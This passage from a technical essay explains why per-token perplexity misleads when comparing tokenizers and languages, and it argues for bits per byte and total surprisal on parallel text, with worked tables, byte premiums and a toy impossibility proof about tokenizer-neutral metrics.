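Extra tokens lower the average loss per token only if their own loss is below that average, which isn't the case in an untrained model. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that a newly initialized model gives nearly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its perplexity is about the vocabulary size. Before training, GPT-2's perplexity would therefore have been about 50,000 in every language. At 10.8 nats per token, the English sentences would have totaled about 275 nats and the Russian ones about 1,200. Russian gets its advantage during training, as the model learns which tokens can follow one another.

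A model that has learned very little can still have a low perplexity if its text is split into many tokens. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to each of the 11,172 Korean syllable characters in Unicode and none to anything else. Its loss on Korean syllables is 9.3 nats per character. If each character is a single token, the perplexity is 11,172. If each character takes three tokens, the loss averages 3.1 nats per token, and the perplexity is the cube root of 11,172, or about 22.

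The Russian alphabet has 33 letters. Ignoring spaces and capitals, a model that has learned only the alphabet, and so gives every letter the same probability, has a perplexity of 33 if each letter is one token and 5.7 if each letter is two. GPT-2 encodes some Cyrillic letters as one token and others as two. In an example from Petrov and colleagues, the four-letter Bulgarian word *защо* ("why") becomes six tokens, because *а* and *о* take one token each while *з* and *щ* take two each. GPT-2's perplexity on Russian is 9.45, which is between 5.7 and 33, and even 33 is lower than its perplexity on English.

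Some bytes in a character are easier to predict than others. In running text in one script, the first byte is very easy to predict. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) lists one possible first byte for Tamil and Georgian letters, four for Korean syllables and six for Chinese characters. The later bytes can each take up to 64 values. Kim (2026) explains in *The Right Byte First* that 8 of the 24 bits in a three-byte character are fixed markers, and that the first byte holds only 4 of the 16 bits that identify the character. A model reading Hindi byte by byte can predict the opening E0 and usually the A4 after it, so most of the uncertainty is in the last byte.

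Kim had small models decide whether the next code point belonged to the current written character, as a vowel sign does, or started a new one. When the models saw only the first UTF-8 byte of that code point, their average error rate across 17 languages with Indian-derived scripts was 8.76%. With Kim and Jung's encoding, which puts the more informative byte first, it was 0.06%.

The later bytes are still easier to predict than ordinary tokens. Guessing uniformly among 64 values gives a loss of 4.2 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly from GPT-2's whole vocabulary. Letter frequencies and spelling patterns reduce the loss further.

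Jang and colleagues provide evidence that splitting characters can leave total surprisal almost unchanged. They trained small models on the same text in different encodings and added up the surprisal of all the pieces of each character. For Tamil and Georgian, the encoding made no significant difference. The finest encoding they tried for Georgian produced sequences almost seven times as long as an encoding with one token per letter. If a model had a perplexity of 8 with whole letters, spreading the same total surprisal over seven times as many tokens would give a perplexity of about 1.35.

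In Chinese and Korean, by contrast, more compact encodings generally predicted the characters better, so splitting characters into more tokens increased the total negative log-likelihood. Jang and colleagues suggest that this is because a Chinese or Korean character carries much more information than a Tamil or Georgian letter. Perplexity can still fall if the total grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

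Splitting a word into several tokens affects perplexity much as splitting a character does. *Ask a Local* (2025) compares models with different tokenizers and gives the example of "Word", which one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits into "Wo" and "rd". Once "Wo" has appeared, "rd" is easier to guess, so averaging over tokens favours models that split more words. To avoid this bias, the paper uses the highest perplexity among each word's tokens instead of the average.

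All of this requires the model to have had some exposure to the script. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tested whether a model could complete characters from their opening bytes with no other context. The model did well on common characters. For four-byte Chinese characters absent from its training data, it often identified that four bytes were needed but had difficulty predicting valid later bytes. GPT-2's training text cannot have been purely English, since its tokenizer has single tokens for common Cyrillic and Arabic letters. For a script that a model has never seen, fragmentation might lower perplexity much less.

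### When foreign words raise perplexity

A few foreign words instead raise the perplexity of a short English text. The first byte of a Russian letter is very easy to predict within Russian text but hard to predict in the middle of an English sentence, where the model assigns most of the probability to another English word. If the Russian stops after a few tokens, there are too few easily predicted tokens to offset the high loss at the switch.

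The losses in this invented example are chosen to resemble the GPT-2 results. Each English token has a loss of 3.9 nats. The first Russian token has a loss of 12 nats, and each one after it has a loss of 2.2 nats. Returning to English adds 3 nats to the loss on the next English token.

| Text | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 English tokens | 12 | 46.8 | 49 |
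| The same with a 3-token Russian word inside | 15 | 66.2 | 83 |
| The same with a 10-token Russian phrase inside | 22 | 81.6 | 41 |
| 120 English tokens with the 3-token word inside | 123 | 487.4 | 53 |
| 110 Russian tokens alone | 110 | 251.8 | 9.9 |

The short Russian word raises the perplexity of the short text from 49 to 83, but barely changes that of a text ten times as long. The longer phrase lowers the perplexity below that of pure English. With these numbers, a Russian insertion of up to seven tokens raises the perplexity and one of eight or more lowers it, however long the English text is. A perplexity filter could therefore flag an English question that contains one Russian name and accept a page of meaningless Russian text.

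A switch between languages raises perplexity less when it is easier to predict. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) trained small models on text that mixed two languages. For English and Spanish, perplexity was 23.9 when the language changed between sentences and 16.6 when it changed within them. According to the paper, this is likely because words within a sentence give better clues that a switch is coming. A model trained almost entirely on English has had little chance to learn such clues.

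Part of the rise may come from where writers switch languages rather than from the foreign word itself. *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design* (2024) used a Chinese language model to examine where writers of Chinese switch to another language. They tended to switch where the next word was hard to predict, and words at such points had high surprisal even in sentences without a switch.

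Perplexity can also rise with the token count when a whole text is unfamiliar. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) compared historical Russian and Italian texts with modernized versions. The old spelling required about 25% to 30% more tokens in both languages. Perplexity rose only modestly for the Russian texts, but the 17th-century Italian texts had on average 2.4 times the perplexity of their modernized versions, and an academic work of 1687 had more than 3.2 times. Total surprisal must therefore have grown faster than the number of tokens in both languages, and much faster in Italian. A text's token count alone is not enough to predict whether its perplexity will be too high or too low.

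### Vocabulary size within one language

Even within one language, a larger vocabulary tends to raise perplexity, because it splits a text into fewer tokens and the average surprisal per token is higher. Suppose one model splits an English paragraph into 100 tokens with a total surprisal of 300 nats, and another model with a larger vocabulary splits it into 75 tokens with a total of 280 nats. The second model predicts the paragraph better, but its perplexity is 42, compared with 20 for the first.

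In the extreme case of untrained models, perplexity equals vocabulary size, so a model with 8,192 tokens appears ten times better than one with 81,920, although neither has learned anything. Training does not remove the bias. In the main experiments of *Apples to Apples?*, models with smaller vocabularies ranked better by perplexity regardless of language.

The same problem arises when researchers use perplexity to choose a tokenizer. *The Art of Breaking Words* (2025) compares tokenizers for 15 Indian languages and English, and treats lower perplexity as a sign of better tokenization. With BPE, the perplexity for Hindi fell from 97.12 to 36.17 when the tokenizer separated certain diacritics before learning its merges. If total surprisal had stayed the same, 28% more tokens would have produced the entire drop, and separating diacritics could plausibly add that many. When the tokenizer separated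 all diacritics, the perplexity was 54.68, so the number of separated marks cannot fully explain the differences. Token counts or total surprisals would show how much of the change came from better prediction.

### Signs that a cross-language perplexity is an artefact

In *mGPT*, Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022) published a multilingual model's perplexities in 61 languages. They divided surprisal by the number of characters to make candidate tokenizers comparable, but by the number of tokens when they compared languages. The larger version of the model had a perplexity between 2 and 10 in most languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Bashkir. Languages in non-Latin scripts had significantly lower perplexities on average than those in Latin script. Languages with more training documents tended, if anything, to have higher perplexities, but this correlation was not significant.

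Shliazhko and colleagues suggest that the small corpora mostly contain Wikipedia articles on a narrow range of topics, which would make held-out text from the same corpus easy to predict. That could well be part of the explanation, but the model uses a byte-level tokenizer, so fragmentation could produce the same pattern, and the published perplexities cannot separate the two causes. The test texts also differed between languages. Even a parallel text would not have made the comparison simple, because, as *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) points out, a change of language changes both how the tokenizer splits the text and the distribution the text comes from. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) consider comparisons between models fair when the test set and the segmentation are the same, but two languages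 never meet that condition.

Several signs suggest that a difference in perplexity between languages comes from the measurement:

- **No token counts.** The authors report an average per token but give neither the number of tokens nor the total surprisal, so readers cannot repeat the calculation made above for GPT-2.
- **Low perplexity where premiums are high.** The languages that need the most tokens for the same content appear to be the easiest.
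- **A best language that the model hardly saw.** Besides GPT-2, *Apples to Apples?* gives the example of BLOOM, an open multilingual model that has its lowest perplexity on Russian although Russian makes up 0% of its listed training data.
- **A perplexity below the size of the alphabet.** If the tokenizer splits the language into letters or bytes, a model can reach such a score by learning little more than which letters exist.
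- **Poor results on other tests.** A model with a very low perplexity should do better than chance on basic grammar in that language.
- **A different order by total surprisal.** If the model has a lower perplexity in one language but a higher total surprisal on the same content, the number of tokens accounts for the reversal.
- **Different vocabulary sizes.** When each language has its own model, the ranking may simply follow the sizes of the vocabularies.
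- **Different test texts.** Subtitles in one language and legal documents in another would differ in perplexity even with perfectly equal tokenization.
- **Many unknown tokens.** The model may score well by predicting the unknown token again and again.

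## Converting a per-token score to characters or bytes

A tokenizer can change a text's perplexity without changing its total surprisal. Dividing the total by a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters or bytes, avoids this. For a text with C characters, B bytes and a total surprisal of S nats,

$$\text{bits per character}=\frac{S}{C\,\ln 2}\qquad\qquad\text{bits per byte}=\frac{S}{B\,\ln 2}$$

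Dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits. Evaluation software often reports only the average surprisal per token, ℓ, in nats. Since S is ℓ times the number of tokens N,

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N}{B}\times\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}=\frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 \mathrm{PPL}$$

In words, bits per byte is tokens per byte times bits per token. Replacing B with C gives the formula for characters.

Suppose two models with different tokenizers each assign a total surprisal of 700 nats to the same text of 1,000 bytes.

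| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Nats per token | 2.80 | 1.75 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 5.75 |
| Bits per token | 4.04 | 2.52 |
| Tokens per byte | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A filter with a perplexity threshold of 10 would flag this text with the first model and pass it with the second. Any threshold in bits per byte would give the same result with either model. If the text is plain English, with one byte per character, it also has 1.01 bits per character. If it consists of Cyrillic letters at two bytes each, it has only 500 characters and 2.02 bits per character, so the choice of unit matters when scripts differ.

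*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for its large English training corpus. The GPT-2 tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte there, or one token for every 3.4 bytes, so a loss of 2.5 nats per token would correspond to 1.06 bits per byte. This ratio must be measured on the text being evaluated, because it varies even between parts of the corpus. The English figure would be too low for Russian, which GPT-2 splits into shorter pieces.

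The idea is much older than current tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo's history of the metric starts with Claude Shannon, who measured the entropy of English in bits per letter in 1951. Researchers later scored character-level models in bits per character, although several results reported this way on enwik8, a test file of Wikipedia text, were in bits per byte. In a 2019 blog post, Sabrina Mielke stated the general principle that scores are comparable across segmentations if the denominator does not depend on the segmentation. OpenAI reported bits per byte for GPT-2 on enwik8 the same year.

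Gao and colleagues then made bits per byte their preferred metric, partly because they considered it invariant to the tokenization scheme. Many papers have since repeated that claim. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out an exception, Paloma, a 2024 benchmark that also reports bits per byte. Its documentation warns that dividing by bytes only partly corrects for different vocabularies, and recommends comparing models with the same vocabulary.

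### Counting choices that change the result

Gao and colleagues also prefer bytes because "character" is ambiguous in Unicode. The Hindi word की ("of") looks like one character but consists of two code points, a consonant and a vowel sign, which take six bytes. If a model's loss on the word is 6 bits, that is 6 bits per visible character, 3 per code point or 1 per byte. Programming languages also measure length differently. The emoji 😀 has a length of 1 in Python, which counts code points, and 2 in JavaScript, which counts 16-bit units.

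Byte counts depend on Unicode normalization, because accents stored separately from their letters take extra bytes. If someone scores the 1,000-byte text but divides by the length of a 1,100-byte copy with separate accents, the result drops from 1.01 to 0.92 bits per byte, even though the model's predictions are no better. The same mismatch arises when a tokenizer normalizes text internally and the evaluator counts the bytes of the original file. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) avoids it by decoding the predicted tokens and counting the bytes of the resulting text. For a filter, the simplest policy is to normalize every text to the same form before scoring it, including the texts used to set the threshold.

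Spaces are easy to miscount because many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. Schaeffer and Koyejo, for example, score the answer letters of a multiple-choice test. With a vocabulary of 413 tokens, a space and the letter B form one token, whose surprisal under an untrained model is log₂ 413 = 8.69 bits. The token is two bytes long, so this is 4.34 bits per byte. Leaving the space out of the byte count would double that figure. If a tokenizer discards repeated spaces or line breaks, the total surprisal doesn't include them, so the byte count shouldn't either.

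A start marker adds no bytes, and it adds no surprisal because the model doesn't have to predict it. Without a start marker, the model gives no probability for the first token, so the evaluator should leave that token's bytes out of the count. An end marker adds surprisal but no bytes. The total describes the complete text if the end marker is included, and any text that begins this way if it is left out. Either choice is reasonable, but mixing them distorts scores for short prompts. An end marker with a surprisal of 7 nats adds 1% to the total for a 700-nat text but 20% for a 35-nat prompt.

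Unknown tokens are a worse problem because changing the denominator can't correct the score. If a tokenizer replaces a 300-byte passage with one unknown token, and the model predicts that token with a loss of 1 nat, the passage scores 0.005 bits per byte. An evaluator can detect this by decoding the tokens and checking that the result matches the original text.

When a filter scores only the start of a long prompt, its total must be divided by the length of that part alone. If the first 250 tokens of a 4,000-byte prompt span 1,000 bytes and total 700 nats, dividing by the full length gives about 0.25 bits per byte instead of 1.01, and a gibberish prompt could pass simply because it is long. The cutoff may also fall inside a character, which doesn't affect a byte count but complicates a character count.

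Truncation also affects how much context the model has. A window of 2,048 tokens covers 8,192 bytes with tokenizer A but only 5,120 with tokenizer B. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that splitting long texts into separate windows, the usual method, favours models with longer windows. Converting to bytes does not correct for that. Overlapping windows reduce the problem but require more computation. Joining documents can create a different problem, because the end of one document becomes context for the next. Gao and colleagues therefore scored each document separately.

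The score for a corpus can be either the average of its texts' scores or their total surprisal divided by their total bytes. If the example included a second text with 100 bytes and a total of 210 nats, or 3.03 bits per byte, the first method would give 2.02 and the second 1.19. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that averaging the scores of individual texts can favour a model with wrong predictions. If a 100-byte text and a 1,000-byte text are equally common, the model with the best average gives the short one a probability of 91% instead of 50%, because each bit in the short text counts ten times as much. Dividing totals does not have this flaw. The choice does not affect the decisions of a filter that scores each text separately, but it does affect any summary of how predictable a language is.

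Token lengths also vary within a text. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) weight each token's bits-per-byte score by the token's length. If an eight-byte token and a one-byte token each take 4 bits, their scores are 0.5 and 4. The plain average is 2.25, but the weighted average is 0.89 bits per byte, which is the pair's 8 bits divided by its 9 bytes.

Even with correct weights, two models with the same overall score can distribute surprisal across a text differently. Wang and colleagues found that a model reading single bytes had near-zero surprisal at many positions and large surprisal at a few, while surprisal was more even for a model reading longer tokens. Averaging the byte model's surprisal over the other model's tokens removed most of the difference. A windowed filter's threshold on very short windows would therefore not carry over between the two models, even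 in bits per byte.

### One string, many tokenizations

The total surprisal so far covers only the token sequence that the tokenizer outputs. If the vocabulary contains "overnight", "over" and "night", the word can also be spelled with two tokens, and the model gives that sequence some probability too. The probability of the string is the sum of the probabilities of all its spellings, so the standard calculation slightly overstates its surprisal.

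Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, estimated how much perplexity falls when a text's probability is summed over its possible tokenizations. They trained English and German models on news and scored a sample of up to 128 tokenizations of each test document, because the number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with length. On held-out English news, summing lowered the perplexity per word from 22.62 to 22.56 at best. On abstracts of scientific papers, which were unlike the training text, it fell by up to 1.9%, from 179.20 to 175.87. On German web text, the largest reduction was 0.9%.

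At that level, a 1.9% reduction in perplexity lowers total surprisal by less than 0.4%, so it probably doesn't matter when filtering ordinary text. Summing matters more for text far from the training data, long and complex words, and comparisons between models with very close scores.

### Untrained models with unequal scores

Once the counting is consistent, two models that give a text the same probability get the same bits per byte, however their tokenizers split the text, as in the worked example. Papers that call the metric "tokenizer-independent" often also mean that it gives no tokenizer an advantage. Schaeffer and Koyejo test this stronger claim with models that have learned nothing.

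Since all V tokens in the vocabulary are about equally likely in an untrained model, each costs log₂ V bits, and the score on any text is

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and lowers the number of tokens. If these effects cancelled out, all untrained models would tie. To check whether they do, Schaeffer and Koyejo trained byte-level BPE tokenizers on 10 gigabytes of text from each of six sources and counted tokens on separate text from the same source. BPE adds merges in a fixed order, so one long list of merges contains the list for every smaller vocabulary. This let them calculate an untrained model's score at every vocabulary size from 256 up to about a million (262,144 for Hindi).

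| Text | Vocabulary with the lowest score | Lowest bits per byte | Bits per byte at the largest vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Program code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| Chinese | none found | – | 3.21 |

With a vocabulary of only the 256 bytes, every text scores exactly 8 bits per byte. For English, expanding the vocabulary from 24,114 tokens to about a million raises the bits per token from 14.6 to 20 (37%) but reduces the number of tokens needed to encode the text by only 12%. The score gets worse because most of the extra tokens are rare words. For Chinese, the score was still falling very slightly near the top of the range of vocabulary sizes, perhaps because text without spaces between words allows more useful long merges.

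The Hindi minimum comes after just 248 merges and is probably due more to the set-up than to Hindi itself. Schaeffer and Koyejo split all the texts with GPT-2's rule, which separates Hindi vowel signs from their consonants before any merge. Their figures imply that the average Hindi token has 3.5 bytes with 504 tokens in the vocabulary and only 4.0 bytes with 262,144, so nearly all the later merges enlarge the vocabulary without shortening the text much. A rule that keeps Hindi words whole would presumably move the minimum to a much larger vocabulary.

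The tokenization algorithm matters as well as the vocabulary size. SuperBPE, a variant of BPE that can merge across word boundaries, produces longer tokens. With a vocabulary of about a million tokens, an untrained model using SuperBPE scores 1.74 bits per byte lower than one using ordinary BPE on the same English text.

These differences exist because BPE has already learned which byte sequences are common and given them their own tokens. Choosing tokens at random therefore produces those sequences far more often than choosing bytes at random does. A tokenizer that learns nothing and cuts text into blocks of k bytes has 256ᵏ possible tokens, so the untrained model scores 8k bits per token, which is 8 bits per byte for every k.

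Training can shrink this head start and even reverse the order. A perfect predictor would have no head start left, because a reversible tokenizer does not change the amount of information in a text, as Wang and colleagues note. They compared byte models with models that use 49,152 tokens of about four bytes each. Untrained, these would score 8 and about 3.9 bits per byte, respectively. After training, the best byte models had lower scores than the larger-vocabulary models with the same number of parameters. However, the byte models used more computation per parameter, and at equal training compute the larger-vocabulary models still had lower scores.

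### Why no metric can treat all tokenizers alike

Would some other metric remove the head start? Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that it would have to give up something else. They consider three desirable properties:

1. **Only the truth scores best.** With a given tokenizer, a model whose predictions match the true probabilities of texts gets a better expected score than any other model.
2. **Same predictions, same score.** Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, even if their tokenizers split it differently.
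3. **Untrained models tie.** They get the same score whichever tokenizer they use, on any kind of text.

No metric can have all three if two tokenizers give their untrained models different predictions. The proof can be followed with a toy language in which every text is two letters long and each letter is *a* or *b*. The first tokenizer has the tokens *a* and *b*. The second also has the token *aa* and always uses it for the text *aa*.

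With the first tokenizer, an untrained model assigns each of the four texts a probability of 1/4. With the second, each token has a probability of 1/3, so *aa* gets 1/3 and the other three texts get 1/9 each. These add up to only 2/3, because the model also assigns probability to token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce for a two-letter text. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives 1/2 for *aa* and 1/6 for each of the others.

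Now assume that some metric has all three properties.

1. Let the texts come from the first untrained model's own distribution, so that all four are equally common. This model's predictions are then exactly true.
2. Build a copy of the second untrained model that uses the first tokenizer. It starts with *a* with probability 2/3, follows *a* with another *a* with probability 3/4, and follows *b* with either letter with probability 1/2. This gives *aa* a probability of 1/2 and every other text 1/6, as required.
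3. By the first property, the first untrained model scores better than the copy, whose predictions are wrong.
4. By the second property, the copy scores the same as the second untrained model, because their predictions are identical.
5. The first untrained model therefore scores better than the second, which contradicts the third property.

The general proof is the same. It requires lossless tokenizers, so that a model using one can copy the predictions of a model using the other. A real network of limited size might not be able to do this, so the theorem concerns what a metric can guarantee for all possible models.

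In the toy language, when all four texts are equally common, the first untrained model needs an average of 2 bits per text and the second needs 2.19. If half the texts are *aa*, as the second model predicts, the second model needs 1.79 bits and the first still needs 2. Each tokenizer has an advantage on text that resembles its vocabulary, but not on every text.

Bits per byte has the first two properties but lacks the third. It still seems the right choice for measuring predictions, since there is no reason for two models that predict a text differently to get the same score. Perplexity lacks both the second and the third. Subtracting the untrained model's bits per byte from the trained model's gives a score with the first and third properties, but this score measures how much training changed the model's bits per byte, so two models with identical predictions can get different scores.

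### Why unigram-normalized loss does not escape

Some researchers instead compare each token's probability with how common the token is. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, divide the probability that the model gives a token in context by the token's overall frequency in the corpus. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) uses the logarithm of this ratio as a loss to predict the best vocabulary size for a model. Write S_u for the total surprisal of the text under a unigram model, which uses only token frequencies and ignores context. The loss is then

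$$\mathcal{L}_u=\frac{S-S_u}{N}$$

A more negative value means that context helps the model more. Dividing by N makes the value depend on the number of tokens again, a dependence that bits per byte removed. If S_u is 1,900 nats with both tokenizers in the worked example, the loss is −4.8 with tokenizer A and −3.0 with tokenizer B, although both models give the text the same probability. In practice, S_u would usually differ between the tokenizers too.

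Roh and colleagues prove that their measure is unaffected by one kind of change in vocabulary. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each "river" in a corpus becomes "river1" or "river2". The model's probability and the word's frequency both halve, so their ratio stays the same. But this change doesn't alter the number of tokens, so the proof does not cover a tokenizer that splits "river" into "riv" and "er", which is the case that matters here. Their experiment also used only whole words, removing rare ones from a vocabulary of 44,000.

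*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* supports the loss by reporting a strong correlation with bits per character, which Schaeffer and Koyejo put at 0.989 after reading 56 data points from the published plot. The points come from models with 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters. Larger models do better on both measures, which alone produces a high correlation. The loss was designed to compare models of the same size, and among those the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. Subtracting each size's average left an overall correlation of 0.057.

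Bits per character was always lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

### Bits per byte and the quality of a model

Developers often treat lower bits per byte as a sign of a better model, and disagreement over this use has drawn a public reply. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested it on released models with the same 24-layer design, trained on the same documents in the same order, but with 85 different tokenizers. They measured bits per byte on each benchmark's own problems and reference answers and compared it with the benchmark score. A useful metric should have a strong negative correlation with the score. The correlation was −0.30 on grade-school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming tests, and +0.02 on English grammar. Random variation between training runs weakens such correlations,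 but they estimated that it could not explain correlations this weak.

Their explanation is that a test score depends on only part of the total surprisal. In a multiple-choice question, the surprisal of the correct answer has two parts: the surprisal of giving any of the listed answers, and the surprisal of choosing the correct one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated both for 49 models on four tests, and found that changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first. A model can therefore improve its bits per byte by learning the expected format without answering more questions correctly.

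In a reply on X on October 8, 2026, the tokenization researcher Tomasz Limisiewicz argued that bits per byte should be measured on a held-out part of the training mixture, where it gives a good though imperfect early signal of performance across tokenizers. The data partly support him. Bits per byte measured on such text had a rank correlation of −0.65 with mathematics scores, −0.26 and −0.16 with scores on the programming tests, and +0.11 with grammar scores. The last two correlations are compatible with no relationship.

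Schaeffer and Koyejo object that the sign of the correlation depends on the text chosen. When they used multilingual text, models with worse bits per byte tended to do better on grammar and on one of the programming tests. They also point out that, for the same tokenizers, the correlation with mathematics scores was only −0.22 when the text was the mathematics problems themselves. This makes it doubtful that the held-out score measures mathematical skill directly, but a score can be an early signal of a skill without measuring it directly. Limisiewicz's claim is reasonable for mathematics and weak for the other three tests.

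*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), which Limisiewicz also co-wrote, is more cautious than his reply. In its experiments, byte models had better bits per byte than a model trained on ordinary tokens but did worse on benchmarks. It concludes that bits per byte does not allow fair comparison between models with different tokenization schemes and training objectives. The byte models learned from another model's predictions, while the token model learned from text alone, so the tokenizer may not be the main reason for the gap.

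Bits per byte measures how many bits a particular model and its tokenizer need, on average, to encode each byte of a particular text. This is close to what a naturalness filter requires, because the filter scores every text with the same model and tokenizer, and the score doesn't have to predict benchmark results. Within one language, a high value means that the text is improbable for its length, and splitting the text into more tokens doesn't lower the value if the total surprisal stays the same. Across languages, however, the same number of bytes can carry very different amounts of content.

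## Comparing scores between languages

Within one language, ordinary text uses a fairly steady number of bytes for a given amount of content. When one model scores two Russian texts in bits per byte, that rate affects both scores equally and cancels out. English has a different rate, so the rates don't cancel when a Russian text is compared with an English one.

Spelling alone can produce a gap between two languages' scores. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, give the example of Czech *puč* and German *Putsch*, which both mean a coup. Czech writes the final sound with one letter and German with four. Suppose a model predicts each word with a surprisal of 12 bits. The Czech word then has 4 bits per character and the German word 2, although the model predicted both equally well. Per byte the scores are 3 and 2, because č takes two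 bytes. Phonetic transcription wouldn't solve this, since many languages have completely predictable sounds that would lower the average surprisal.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports bits per byte for a model that trained only on synthetic data and then processed Wikipedia text in six languages. After a million bytes, the score had fallen from 8 to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. The paper attributes the differences partly to the number of bytes each script uses per character and partly to how predictable each language and corpus is. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model learned that language especially well.

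### Byte and length premiums

The byte premium of a language is the number of UTF-8 bytes it needs for some content, divided by the number English needs. The length premium is the same ratio in characters. With β for the byte premium and λ for the length premium,

$$\beta=\lambda\times\frac{\text{bytes per character in the language}}{\text{bytes per character in English}}$$

Most Chinese characters take three bytes, but Chinese needs only about a third as many characters as English, so the two effects nearly cancel.

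*A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) computes byte premiums for 1,155 languages. The Chinese value below comes from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same team's software.

| Language | Byte premium |
|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.94 |
| English | 1.00 |
| French | 1.17 |
| Korean | 1.29 |
| Arabic | 1.47 |
| Russian | 1.82 |
| Hindi | 2.37 |
| Khmer | 3.91 |
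| Burmese | 5.10 |

Arnett and colleagues calculated these values from NLLB, a large collection of sentence pairs. They averaged the byte ratios for 2,656 language pairs and fitted a single value per language, so any two languages can be compared. For example, dividing 5.10 by 1.82 gives Burmese a premium of 2.80 over Russian. Small samples give reasonable estimates. Premiums from 100 lines per language pair had a correlation of 0.955 with the full results.

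However, some of the published values look wrong. Irish has a byte premium of 1.97 and Scottish Gaelic 0.99, although the languages are closely related and both use the Latin alphabet. Shan has a published premium of 2.82, but its premium is 3.94 according to the ByT5 counts by Petrov and colleagues on FLORES-200. Mismatched sentence pairs in NLLB may be the cause. Anyone who already has a parallel text for scoring would do better to count its bytes than to look up a premium.

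Much of the extra length carries little extra content. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the FLORES texts with gzip, a byte premium of 4.0 shrank to about 1.7. A language model can also learn to predict most of those redundant bytes.

If R is again the total surprisal of a text in some language divided by that of its English version, then

$$\frac{\text{bits per byte}}{\text{English bits per byte}}=\frac{R}{\beta}\qquad\qquad\frac{\text{bits per character}}{\text{English bits per character}}=\frac{R}{\lambda}$$

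Applied to GPT-2's scores on FLORES sentences, these formulas give the following results. Every column is relative to English.

| Language | Surprisal per token | Bits per byte | Bits per character (estimated) | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 1.37 | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| Arabic | 0.64 | 1.72 | 3.1 | 2.53 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 2.97 | about 9 | 2.80 |

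The estimates for characters assume 2.9 bytes per character in Chinese and 1.8 in Russian and Arabic, where letters take two bytes and spaces take one. The byte premiums come from NLLB rather than FLORES, so the second decimal places mean little.

English has the worst score per token but the best in every other column. The other three languages keep the same order in those columns, but the gaps between them vary widely. Chinese has only 12% more total surprisal than Russian, but 2.2 times as many bits per byte and about 3.5 times as many bits per character. A filter that allowed up to twice the English average in bits per byte would pass a typical Russian or Arabic sentence and flag a typical Chinese one.

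Bits per byte can rank two languages in the opposite order from total surprisal. A Burmese text could have five times the total surprisal of its English version and still score slightly lower in bits per byte. A single bits-per-byte threshold would then be easier for Burmese text to pass than for Chinese text, for reasons unrelated to how natural the text is.

Researchers still compare raw perplexities between languages. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) treats low perplexity as a sign of fluency and concludes that, in the XNLI dataset, the Hindi sentences are the most fluent and the English ones the least. But the Hindi sentences are translations of the English ones. A tokenizer that splits Hindi into many pieces could easily produce this result.

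### Total surprisal on parallel text

The alternative is to hold the content constant. An evaluator scores translations of the same sentences in each language and compares the total surprisal, without dividing by the number of tokens, bytes or characters.

Cotterell and colleagues divide each language's total bits by the number of characters in the English version, which gives bits per English character. The divisor is the same for every language, so it doesn't affect the ranking and only makes the scores independent of the test text's length. Multiplying bits per byte by a byte premium measured on the same text gives bits per English byte, which is nearly the same score.

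A separate character-level model was trained for each of 21 languages on the same European Parliament speeches. Six of the results show how much the choice of divisor affects the scores.

| Language | Bits per character | Bits per English character |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| English | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| German | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Czech | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Hungarian | 1.04 | 1.09 |

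Measured in bits per character, French appears easier to predict than English, and German easier than Czech. Both orders reverse when each language's total bits are divided by the number of characters in the English text instead. English then moves from eighth place among the 21 languages to a tie for first with Danish.

Information Parity, which Alexander Tsvetkov and Alon Kipnis introduced in 2024, is the English total divided by the total for the other language. Poelman and de Lhoneux give the formula as

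$$\mathrm{IP}=\frac{S_{\text{English}}}{S_{\text{other language}}}$$

Information Parity is 1/R, so GPT-2 scores 0.40 for Russian and Arabic and 0.36 for Chinese. Within one model, it ranks languages exactly as total surprisal does. It is less useful for comparing models, because a model that predicts English and Russian equally badly gets a perfect score of 1 for Russian.

### Practical details of scoring parallel text

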